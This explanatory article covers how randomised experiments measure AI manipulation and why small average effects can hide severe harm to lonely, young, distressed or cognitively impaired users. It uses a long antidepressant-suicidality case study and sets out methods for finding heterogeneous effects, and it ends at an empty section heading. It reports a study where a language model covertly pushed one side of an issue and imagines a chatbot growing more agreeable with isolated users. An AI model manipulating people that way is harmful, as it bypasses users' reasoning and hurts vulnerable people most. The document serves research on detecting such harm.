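# Average Effects and Concentrated Harm: Measuring AI Manipulation of Vulnerable Users

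## What does an average effect measure, and who counts as a vulnerable user?

Many people now talk to chatbots about their money, health, politics and unhappiness, and some of those conversations change what a person believes or does. AI manipulation occurs when the system causes such a change by getting around the person's ability to reason. Researchers mostly study it with randomised experiments and usually report the average effect, which is the mean difference between people who talked to the system and comparable people who did not. How well that average reflects the risk to a lonely pensioner or a fourteen-year-old depends on what it averages over.

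### Two outcomes for every person

For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a change to farm subsidies. About a third, chosen at random, then read flip cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked for at least five turns with a language model that had covert instructions to push one side. Everyone then rated the belief again and made some small decisions, such as whether to give up part of a bonus payment for the cause.

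Let Y(1) be the score a participant would give after talking to the model and Y(0) the score she would give after reading the cards. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the model's effect on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Because she either talks to the model or reads the cards, nobody can observe both scores. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

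Holland showed that testing the same person under both conditions, one after the other, works only if her response doesn't depend on when the test happens and the first test doesn't affect the second. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone whose headache persists without aspirin and later goes away with it. The headache might have gone away by then anyway, so for statistical purposes the person before and the person after are two different subjects. A light switch meets both of Holland's conditions well enough, but a person who has already heard an argument does not.

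So researchers estimate the average effect instead of each individual's. The table illustrates this with four imaginary participants. It shows both potential outcomes for each person, although in a real study researchers could observe only one.

| Participant | Y(1), after the model | Y(0), after the cards | Own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| B | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 43 | −3 |
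| D | 78 | 54 | +24 |

The average treatment effect is the mean of the last column, 5 points. In symbols, with E for the mean over everyone:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The average effect is measurable because researchers can estimate the two means on the right-hand side, here 57.5 and 52.5, from different people. Suppose chance sends A and C to the model and B and D to the cards. The researchers see 51 and 40 in one group and 61 and 54 in the other, and conclude that the model lowered scores by 12 points, when it actually raised them by 5 on average. But the average result across all six ways to split four people into two pairs is exactly 5. Random assignment therefore doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the effect, and with thousands of participants the error of any single draw becomes small.

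Without random assignment, comparing treated and untreated people can mislead at any sample size. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that makes them about half a point worse on average. If a doctor could foresee each patient's effect and treated only those the treatment would not harm, the treated patients would end up 2.17 points better off than the untreated ones. If the doctor flipped a coin instead, the difference would be −0.55, which is close to the true effect. Lonely people who seek out a companion chatbot are not randomly assigned to it either, so comparing them with people who did not seek one out is weak evidence about what the chatbot did to them.

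Even a perfectly estimated average describes only the group as a whole. In the table, the average is positive, although three of the four participants did not move towards the model at all and D moved by nearly five times the average. Akbulut and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which also describe groups. One example is the odds that a participant's belief crossed to the model's side, divided by the same odds among card readers. Holland wrote that when effects vary a lot and we care about one particular person, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

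### Averages within groups

If the effect were the same for everyone, the average would equal each person's effect. Researchers can check in part whether this is true by estimating the average effect in each subgroup of the sample. If the subgroup averages differ, the effect varies between people.

Each of these is a conditional average effect, meaning the average treatment effect among people who share stated characteristics:

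τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X is any characteristic the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or a loneliness score, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". When τ(x) changes with x, X is a moderator, so knowing it in advance helps predict how large the effect will be. Effect heterogeneity is a broader term for all the variation between people in Y(1) − Y(0), whether or not anyone has recorded the characteristic that explains it.

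The overall average effect is the average of the conditional effects, weighted by group size. With two groups, it is τ = π₁τ₁ + π₀τ₀, where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the sample. A group that makes up a twentieth of the sample contributes a twentieth of its effect to the overall average, and a group that is absent from the sample contributes nothing.

A subgroup average can hide large differences between the people in the subgroup, though many researchers describe it as an individual effect. Vegetabile (2021) objects to this in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, using a simple model in which each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is recorded and z is not. With the right negative correlation, x and z cancel out on average, so the conditional effect is 1 at every value of x, and a researcher who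 grouped people by x would find no moderation. Yet with the spreads Vegetabile chose, the effect is negative for more than a third of people at every value of x. Randomisation does not help, because z was not recorded.

A study that asked about age but not recent bereavement could report flat results across ages while some of the bereaved responded differently. Whether someone is recently bereaved can also change from month to month. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out that one person's effect can vary over time, so a sample's average on the day of the study need not match the same people's average on another day. They found that different versions of the "average effect" can differ even in whether they are positive or negative.

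### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, leaving the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts to help them make a good decision about their health with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision.

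The definitions build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. In its example, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body.

Process harm is the wrong a manipulative attempt does by failing to respect a person's ability to decide for herself. On the DeepMind definition, every manipulative attempt does this harm, even if it fails. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that works against her interests. Rational persuasion does no process harm on this account, but it can still lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a system that gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, after which the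 person develops an eating disorder.

They also note that persuading users to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. Process harm can also depend on the person. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow are not rational persuasion and are closer to disguised manipulation. By that reasoning, a paragraph that one reader can judge for themselves might bypass the judgement of a reader with dementia.

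Akbulut and colleagues use proxies for both harms. For process harm, they count how often the model's replies contain any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. For outcome harm, they measure changes in belief and behaviour, which is a loose proxy. A changed preference between two made-up food supplements is not harm, and the researchers say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Their results show how much people changed, but not how much a given change would harm them.

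### Who is vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances make manipulation more likely to succeed, or more harmful when it does. For example, a chatbot might persuade two people to make the same risky investment, with the same shift on a scale from 0 to 100, but only the one who is in debt loses money needed for rent.

"Vulnerable" can describe members of a group, such as children or people with dementia, or people going through a temporary situation, such as a bereavement, a debt or a manic episode. Experimenters can easily record age and use it as a moderator, but a temporary situation is likely to go unrecorded, like Vegetabile's z.

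*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on groups. It says that lists of vulnerable groups have no natural end and that their entries overlap, so it is unclear which rule should apply to a user who is seventy-eight, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving a spouse. Lists also treat vulnerability as permanent, although it comes and goes. A person who is fine in January may be vulnerable in March after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. The paper borrows from the bioethicist Florencia Luna the idea that vulnerability comes in layers, which circumstances add and remove, and that it is always vulnerability to something in particular.

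But Xu and colleagues keep the list only to raise the baseline of care for members of the listed groups, and would let the situation decide the response. Their main worry about children is that thousands of ordinary conversations will shape a child's idea of what a relationship is before the child can question it. This would not be visible in any single conversation, so age is the only warning available.

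The rating scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, is closer to the situational sense. It defines vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy. One of its examples of a user who is not vulnerable is someone who had a bad car accident three years ago, still gets anxious on highways, and is doing much better with a therapist's help. A history of trauma alone does not make a user vulnerable on this scale. Both senses can also apply to the same person. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, belongs to a diagnostic group for years but has mania in episodes.

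Four groups come up again and again in discussions of chatbot harm, and the evidence is easiest to sort by them:

- Lonely users have less company than they want.
- Young users are children and adolescents, and in some studies people in their early twenties.
- Distressed users are in acute emotional suffering or have a mental illness, which covers anything from grief to psychosis.
- Cognitively impaired users have reduced memory, understanding or judgement, as in dementia or intellectual disability.

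Being young or having dementia usually puts someone in a vulnerable group for years, while loneliness and distress depend more on circumstances, though many people stay lonely for decades. These groups overlap heavily. Xu and colleagues, for example, mention a bereaved adolescent in an isolated household, who is young, distressed and very likely lonely.

The evidence for singling these people out varies in strength. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health and loneliness among the factors that affect how easily a person is swayed. Most of their evidence comes from psychology, neuroscience and business research, and they say only that they believe it will hold for messages from language models. For loneliness, they cite a slight increase in how much information lonely people shared with companion agents.

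Most members of all four groups are never manipulated by a chatbot. If, for illustration, loneliness doubled the risk of serious harm from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, 998 of every thousand lonely users would still not be seriously harmed. Some would benefit from the conversation. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion systems gave isolated people meaningful support and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to.

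Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation that exploits vulnerable populations to future work, and their averages describe people who signed up through crowd-working platforms. If an experiment like theirs finds that a chatbot shifts beliefs by a few points on average, what can we infer about a lonely, young, distressed or cognitively impaired user?

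## How can a small average effect hide serious harm to a few people?

A chatbot can severely affect a small group of users while barely changing the average, because the average includes everyone else. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about how the chatbot affects a vulnerable user.

### The average as a weighted sum

The formula that weights two groups' effects by their shares works for any number of groups. Suppose group 1 has N₁ of the N people and a mean effect of τ₁, group 2 has N₂ and τ₂, and so on, with everyone in exactly one group. A mean multiplied by the number of people is a total, so adding the totals for all k groups and dividing by N gives the average effect for the whole population:

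τ = (N₁τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + … + N_kτ_k) / N = π₁τ₁ + π₂τ₂ + … + π_kτ_k

This is the mixture identity, and it holds for any way of dividing people into groups and any set of effects. It weights each group's effect by the group's share of people, so a very large effect on a very small group can barely change the average.

Suppose a chatbot moves 99% of people by 2 points on a belief scale from 0 to 100, and the other 1% by 40 points. A move of 40 points could take someone from 45, slightly against an idea, to 85, strongly in favour of it. The average effect is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.38 points. If it had moved everyone by 2 points, the average would have been 2.

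Researchers with 2,000 participants could not tell those two situations apart. Suppose half the participants talk to the chatbot, half do not, and the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws the estimate off, is then √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.1 points. The difference between 2.38 and 2 is about a third of that.

With about 70,000 participants, the researchers could probably distinguish an average effect of 2.38 points from one of 2. But they would still not know whether the chatbot had moved a few people a long way, because the average would also be 2.38 if everyone had moved by 2.38 points. The spread of the scores would not help much either. If the large moves were unrelated to people's scores without the chatbot, the standard deviation among chatbot users would rise only from 25 to about 25.3.

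About ten of the 1,000 people who talked to the chatbot would have moved by 40 points, but a participant who ends on 85 might have ended there without the chatbot. Asking people for their beliefs before and after the conversation, as Akbulut and colleagues did, makes large changes easier to see. But some people who never talk to the chatbot also change their answers a lot, so a large change does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

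The average also hides how unequal the harm is. In this example, the 1% account for about a sixth of the average shift. If people start to act against their own interests only after a shift of 30 points, the same 1% bear all of the harm.

Benefits and harms can also cancel out. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the wellbeing of 90% of its users by 3 points out of 100 and lowers that of the other 10% by 27 points. The average effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0, so researchers could correctly report no average effect even though the chatbot harmed a tenth of its users. If those users lost 17 points instead, the researchers would report an average benefit of 1 point.

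### Four routes to concentrated harm

In these examples, everyone got the same chatbot, and people differed only in how much it changed them. Harm can also fall mostly on a few people for other reasons, most of which a typical persuasion experiment would miss.

Some people may be more susceptible, meaning that the same conversation affects them more, as with the 1% in the example above. An experimenter can in principle detect this by giving everyone the same conversation and comparing the effects across groups.

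Some people are far more exposed to AI than others. Suppose each conversation carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm for everybody, and the risks add up. Someone who has ten conversations a year then has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, while someone who has 3,000 has a risk of about 3%, even though both are equally easy to manipulate. An experiment that gives every participant one short conversation removes this difference in exposure.

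The same change in belief can also have worse consequences for some people than for others. Of the two investors, only the one in debt loses her rent money, but an experimenter who measured only belief would record the same effect on both.

Finally, the system may behave differently towards some users. A chatbot that adapts to what people tell it might become warmer or more agreeable with someone who says she has no friends. She might then end up worse off than other users, even if she is no more susceptible, because she had a different conversation. Experimenters would miss this if their participants had no reason to mention such things.

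Of the four routes, only susceptibility is effect heterogeneity in the strict sense, meaning that the same conversation changes some users more than others. Differences in exposure or system behaviour mean that users receive different interventions, while differences in consequences mean that the same change does more damage to some users than to others. So even if experimenters proved that a given conversation changes everyone by the same amount, they would rule out only susceptibility.

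The routes can also combine. If a user is twice as susceptible as a typical user, has twice as many conversations, suffers twice the damage from each change and gets replies that are twice as manipulative, her expected harm could be sixteen times as high. This simplifies by assuming the factors multiply, but the same circumstances could plausibly increase several of them. Someone who lives alone may talk to a chatbot more often, tell it more, and have nobody around to question its advice.

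### What a sample can miss

Suppose one person in 1,000 has some condition that makes a chatbot dangerous for them. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 people includes nobody with the condition is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If only half of the sample talks to the chatbot, the chance that nobody with the condition talks to it is about 61%.

Larger studies are only slightly better at detecting this kind of harm. Roughly 6,700 of the 10,101 participants in the Google DeepMind studies talked to the model. They were not a random sample of the public, but a random sample of that size would have included six or seven people with the condition, spread over nine studies. If the model had moved each of those six or seven people by 40 points, that would have added 0.04 points to the average.

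A related calculation applies when researchers look for serious harm and find none. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. The answer is very close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

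If researchers see no serious harm among 1,000 chatbot users, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300,000 people among 100 million users. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 people among 100 million, they would need to see no cases among 300,000 participants.

The figure of 300,000 people is an upper bound, and a true rate of zero would also fit the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds like this can backfire when people use them in further calculations. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, which means combining the zero with everything else known about the risk. Planning for 300,000 victims based on this study alone would be the mistake the paper describes.

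The rule of three can also set the upper limit on the rate of harm too low, because it assumes that the participants resemble the users and that the researchers would notice any harm. If a study leaves out people with a history of psychosis, finding zero cases among its 1,000 participants puts no limit on the rate among people with that history. A one-hour study also puts no limit on harm that takes months to develop.

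### Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour

When a harm also happens without the product, researchers can't rely on finding zero cases and must compare two rates that are both above zero. Doctors faced this problem with antidepressants. Depressed people often have suicidal thoughts whether or not they take medication, and for years some doctors suspected that the drugs made a few patients worse. One theory was that the drugs gave patients the energy to act on suicidal impulses before their mood improved.

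In 1991, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered whether fluoxetine (Prozac) carried this risk. The manufacturer presented pooled results from its trials, which showed no sign of it. Most of the committee concluded that there was no clear evidence of increased risk in adults (FDA, 2006).

The question came back in 2003, when trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, in children and adolescents raised concern. The FDA then pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. Dawson and Pies (2026) report in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that about 4% of the patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. In October 2004, the FDA ordered manufacturers to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressants.

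Its advisers also asked for the same analysis in adults. Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. They defined suicidality as suicidal thoughts, preparations, attempts and deaths. It was very rare among people who took the drugs for non-psychiatric reasons, so they concentrated on the 77,207 participants with psychiatric conditions.

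In that group, the overall result was mildly reassuring. The odds of suicidality were 17% lower on the drugs than on placebo, which is an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.00. But the results by age were very different:

| Age | Share of participants | Cases on drug | Cases on placebo | Odds ratio | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 9.6% | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 | +5.34 |
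| 25 to 64 | 82.2% | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 | −1.48 |
| 65 and over | 8.2% | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 | −6.34 |
| All ages | 100% | 314 of 50,043 | 197 of 27,164 | 0.83 | −1.28 |

By the mixture identity, the overall difference is the sum of each age group's share multiplied by its difference. That sum is 0.096 × 5.34 − 0.822 × 1.48 − 0.082 × 6.34, or about −1.22 cases per 1,000 people. This is close to the −1.28 in the bottom row, which the researchers estimated separately.

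Harm to the young and benefit to the old nearly cancelled out, which left the average close to the effect among the middle-aged majority. If people under 25 had made up more than about 27% of the participants, and the effect at each age had stayed the same, the drugs would have appeared to increase suicidality overall. Stone and colleagues concluded that their overall estimates did not generalise, because the participants were not chosen to match the ages of people who take antidepressants. An average effect measured on crowd workers has the same weakness.

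The evidence for harm in young adults is good but not overwhelming. For suicidal thoughts and behaviour together, the confidence interval for the odds ratio under 25 runs from 0.97 to 2.71, which just includes no effect. For suicidal behaviour alone, the odds ratio was 2.30, with an interval from 1.04 to 5.09. The strongest evidence is the trend across all ages. The odds ratio for suicidality fell by 2.6% with each year of age, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

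### What it took to find the pattern

A single trial had almost no chance of revealing this. Across 295 psychiatric trials, participants under 25 had 85 cases of suicidality, fewer than one for every three trials. Most of the trials were unpublished, and the published reports seldom mentioned suicidality. The FDA could get the data because companies must report nearly all their trials to it.

Companies had also recorded these events inconsistently. The FDA told them to search their records for text strings such as "overdos-", "hang" and "gas", which also picked up harmless entries such as "epigastric pain". The companies then wrote a short account of each possible case and removed anything that would reveal which treatment the patient had received. Three trained raters classified each account.

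The earlier results in children gave the researchers a reason to look at age, and they decided in advance to check the youngest adults after looking at adults as a whole. They found no sign that the effect differed by sex or ethnicity. They could check age because companies had recorded it for everyone. If the risk had depended on something nobody had recorded, the same 77,207 records would have shown a slight average benefit without revealing who was being harmed.

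The figure for people under 25 is also an average. Stone and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have two separate effects, promoting suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some patients and relieving depression in others. About 5 extra cases per 1,000 young adults could mean that the drugs caused 5 cases and prevented none, or that they caused 15 and prevented 10.

The trials also included few of the patients doctors worry about most, because people at the highest risk of suicide hardly ever enter placebo-controlled trials. Dawson and Pies attribute this to companies wanting to limit their legal liability, and say it leaves a low-risk group unlike the patients psychiatrists see. Most trials lasted eight to ten weeks, and only eight of the 99,231 participants died by suicide, which is too few to establish whether the drugs affect deaths.

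### The dispute over the warning

In May 2007, the FDA extended the boxed warning on antidepressants to young adults. Many researchers have since argued that the warnings did more harm than good by scaring people away from treatment. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied insurance records from 11 American health plans covering about 7.5 million people aged 10 to 64. They compared what happened after the first warnings with a projection of the earlier trend.

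By the second year, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents than the trend predicted and 24% lower among adults under 30. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% higher among adolescents and 34% higher among the young adults, or about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The number of suicides did not change. Antidepressant use also fell by 14.5% among adults aged 30 to 64. The warnings did not target this group, and the pooled trials suggested, if anything, that the drugs slightly benefited them.

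Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) defend the warning in *Duty to Warn*. They point out that the relative figures make the drop in prescriptions sound dramatic when it was less than one percentage point. That is correct for adolescents, whose use fell by 0.7 points, but use among young adults fell by 1.2 points. Their criticism of the poisoning measure is stronger. Lu and colleagues cite a study to validate the measure, but in that study's American data, about a third of such poisonings were not suicide attempts, and the measure missed most real attempts.

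Later work has not settled the matter. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. It reports that mental health care declined after the warnings and that poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Only one study checked whether doctors were monitoring patients more closely, the purpose of the warnings, and it found no evidence that they were. But Soumerai and Lu worked on both the review and the 2014 study, so the two are not independent.

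Marc Stone, who led the FDA's analysis of adults, rejected this line of argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. He predicted that further studies would mostly reinforce worries about "something that did not happen". The passage is reproduced in *Suicide Warnings on Antidepressants Debated in NEJM* on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry.

The evidence that antidepressants make some young people suicidal comes from randomised trials. The evidence that warnings about this risk backfired is weaker, because it comes from comparing periods before and after the warnings, when other things were changing too. Both claims could still be true, since a drug can harm a few young patients while a warning about it leaves a larger number without treatment that would have helped them.

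Regulators are still trying to warn the few patients at risk without frightening everyone else. In October 2026, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for antidepressant leaflets, along with a card for patients. It said the aim was not to discourage people from using the drugs, and told patients to speak to a health professional before stopping them.

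## How do researchers estimate effects that differ from person to person?

Regulators can warn the few people a product harms only if someone has worked out who they are. FDA analysts did this for antidepressants by comparing patients of different ages, because earlier results in children had suggested that age mattered. Researchers also have more general ways to look for unequal effects in an experiment, each with its own limitations.

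### Interaction terms

The simplest method adds one term to a regression, which is an equation that predicts each participant's score. Let T be 1 for people who talk to a chatbot and 0 for people who do not, and let X be 1 for lonely people and 0 for everyone else. The researchers then fit

Y = a + bT + cX + d(T × X)

Suppose people who are not lonely score 50 on average without the chatbot and 52 with it, while lonely people score 46 without it and 54 with it. Then a is 50, and b is 2, the chatbot's effect on people who are not lonely. The value of c is −4, the difference between lonely people and others without the chatbot. The chatbot raises lonely people's scores by 8 points, which is b + d, so d is 6. This is the interaction term, the difference between the two conditional average effects. Because loneliness was not randomly assigned, lonely people may also differ from others in age,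 health or much else, so the interaction term does not show that loneliness itself makes people easier to move.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used interaction terms to analyse an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, in which a language model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Among 1,047 Trump supporters, those who heard the case for Trump ended up 2.2 points more likely to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who heard the case for Harris. This effect shrank by 2.6 points for each standard deviation increase in supporters' earlier likelihood of voting, so the predicted effect was about 4.8 points for a supporter who began one standard deviation below the average. But at least half of these supporters started at 100 and could not go higher, which Lin and colleagues think probably explains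 the pattern. An interaction can therefore arise from the limits of a rating scale even if everyone is equally persuadable.

An interaction term also covers only the traits and patterns that researchers thought to include. If a chatbot strongly affects teenagers and people over 80 but hardly affects anyone in between, a single term for age could come out at zero, because it can only represent an effect that rises or falls steadily with age.

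### Causal forests

When researchers have recorded many traits and don't know which ones matter, they can use an algorithm to search for them. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the causal forest, which works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random part of the participants and divides them into two halves.
2. In one half, it tries out yes-or-no questions, such as "older than 30?" or "loneliness above 6 out of 10?". It keeps the question that best separates people with large effects from people with small ones, and then does the same within each resulting group until the groups are small. The result is a tree, and the final groups are its leaves.
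3. It sorts the other half of the participants into the leaves. In each leaf, it subtracts the average score of untreated people from the average score of treated people.
4. It repeats all this for many trees, each with a new random draw. A person's predicted effect is the average of the estimates from the leaves she falls into.

An ordinary decision tree separates people with different outcomes, whereas a causal tree separates people whom the treatment changes by different amounts. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a standard formula for scoring a split into groups of n₁ and n₂ people with estimated effects τ₁ and τ₂:

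score = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)² × (τ₁ − τ₂)²

The fraction lowers the score of very uneven splits. The imaginary chatbot moves 1% of people by 40 points and everyone else by 2. Even with the exact effects, separating the 1% would score only 0.01 × 0.99 × 38², about 14.3. A split into two equal halves would get the same score if their effects differed by only 7.6 points. The formula measures how much a split improves predictions averaged over everybody, so a causal forest has some of the same weakness as the average effect.

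Each tree also gets few members of a small group. Among 2,000 participants, about 20 would belong to the 1%. A tree that draws half of the participants would get about ten of them, five for choosing the questions and five for estimating the effect.

Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it never uses the same person's outcome both to choose the questions that divide people into groups and to estimate effects within those groups. Without this rule, the forest would exaggerate differences between groups. A search through hundreds of possible groups will find some in which the treated people happened to score high, and an estimate based on the same people would include that luck. In new people, the luck averages out. The forest still uses everyone's data, because each participant helps to choose questions in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

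Honesty still has a drawback, since it leaves each tree with fewer people for choosing its questions. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without honesty on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honesty worked reasonably well when differences in effect were small or hard to detect. When the differences were large, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests without honesty. Honesty is probably still worth using when researchers want to know whether a vulnerable group exists at all, because reporting a group that doesn't exist would be a serious error.

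### Checking whether the differences are real

A causal forest will predict different effects for different people even if the true effect is the same for everyone. Researchers can't check a prediction against the person's actual effect, which nobody observes. Wager and Athey proved that the predictions approach the true conditional effects as the sample grows, and that researchers can put confidence intervals around them. But Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that this proof requires a very small number of recorded traits. They argue that with many traits, no method is guaranteed to recover the conditional effects without strong assumptions.

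Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend treating an algorithm's predictions of individual effects as a rough guide and testing them on people the algorithm has not seen. Researchers train the algorithm on half the participants, rank the other half by predicted effect, and divide the ranking into, say, five groups. They then compare treated and untreated people within each group. If the actual effect in the top fifth is no larger than in the bottom fifth, the predictions were probably noise. A single random split could mislead by chance, and researchers could be tempted to pick the split they like best, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure with many splits and report the medians.

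They also use a calibration test, which fits a straight line through actual and predicted effects:

actual effect = β₁ + β₂ × (predicted effect − average prediction)

If β₂ is 1, the predicted differences are the right size on average. If it is 0, they have no linear relation to the real differences.

Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, applied both checks to simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 American schools. The data were modelled on a real trial of a short intervention that encouraged pupils to believe intelligence can grow. The estimated effect was 0.053 larger for pupils whose predicted effect was above the median than for the rest, with a margin of error of 0.071. The calibration coefficient was 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31. Neither result was statistically significant.

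When Athey and Wager ignored which school each pupil attended, the forest's predictions varied almost six times as much, and the calibration test seemed to find clear differences in the effect. These differences disappeared when they trained the forest on four-fifths of the schools and tested it on the others, because the forest had learned patterns specific to the schools it was trained on. Researchers running a persuasion experiment could make the same mistake if they ignored which topic each person discussed with the chatbot.

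A narrower test did better than the general search. The organisers of the exercise had named two traits in advance, and one of them, how common it was in a school to see intelligence as fixed, seemed to predict the effect (p = 0.003). When researchers have good reason to suspect that a trait matters, testing it directly can reveal a difference that a general search misses.

Lapenta, Strittmatter and Vergara Merino (2026), in *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, introduced a test of whether the average effect varies in any way with a chosen set of traits. The variation doesn't have to follow a straight line or show up in ranked groups. But even if the test finds no variation, effects could still differ greatly from person to person for reasons unrelated to those traits.

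### Quantiles and variances

Other methods need no recorded traits, because they compare the whole spread of scores among people who talked to the chatbot with the spread among those who did not. A quantile effect is the difference between the two groups' scores at the same percentile, such as the 90th. This difference usually isn't the effect on the people near the top.

The four imaginary participants A to D, whose potential outcomes averaged 57.5 with the model and 52.5 without it, show why. Ranking the scores in each column separately gives:

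| Rank | Score with the model | Score without the model | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 43 | −3 |
| Second | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| Third | 61 | 54 | +7 |
| Highest | 78 | 61 | +17 |

The average is still 5, but nobody moved by 7 or 17 points. The bottom row compares D's 78 with B's 61, but D moved by 24 points and B didn't move at all. Quantile effects match individual effects only if the treatment leaves everyone in the same order.

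Quantile effects are still useful for finding out whether a chatbot leaves more people with very low wellbeing, regardless of who those people are. If the effects differ across quantiles, the chatbot can't have moved everyone by the same amount. But even if they are all zero, some people may have been harmed. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, considers a treatment that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and the correlation between a person's scores with and without the treatment is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth still lose about 20 points on average. If the correlation is 0.5, they lose about 44.

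Nobody can measure that correlation. But conditional effects limit how well the worst-affected tenth of people can do, because on average they must do at least as badly as the tenth with the worst conditional effects. Kallus applied this limit to a hypothetical change in job-search counselling in France and found that a small average benefit came with harm to a substantial part of the population.

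Researchers can also compare the variance of scores in the treatment and control groups. A treatment that changed everyone's score by the same amount would leave the variance unchanged, so a difference in variance means that effects differ from person to person. *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)* (2022) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses this method to look for unequal effects in its user experiments.

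Equal variances, however, do not mean equal effects. Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, worked out how much the variances can reveal. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without treatment, then

|σ₁ − σ₀| ≤ standard deviation of individual effects ≤ σ₁ + σ₀

With a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups, the individual effects could have a standard deviation anywhere from 0 to 50 points. In *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) used this to criticise several research groups who had argued from similar variances in depression trials that there was little to gain from matching patients to treatments. The same variances are compatible with many levels of benefit.

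The lower limit is almost useless for rare, large effects. The chatbot that moves 1% of people by 40 points raises the standard deviation of scores from 25 to about 25.3. From this, researchers could conclude only that the standard deviation of the individual effects is at least 0.3 points, when it is really 3.8. They would need roughly 120,000 participants even to detect the rise. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) similarly concludes that trial data in general can show that effects vary, but can't show by how much without an untestable assumption.

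### The share of people harmed

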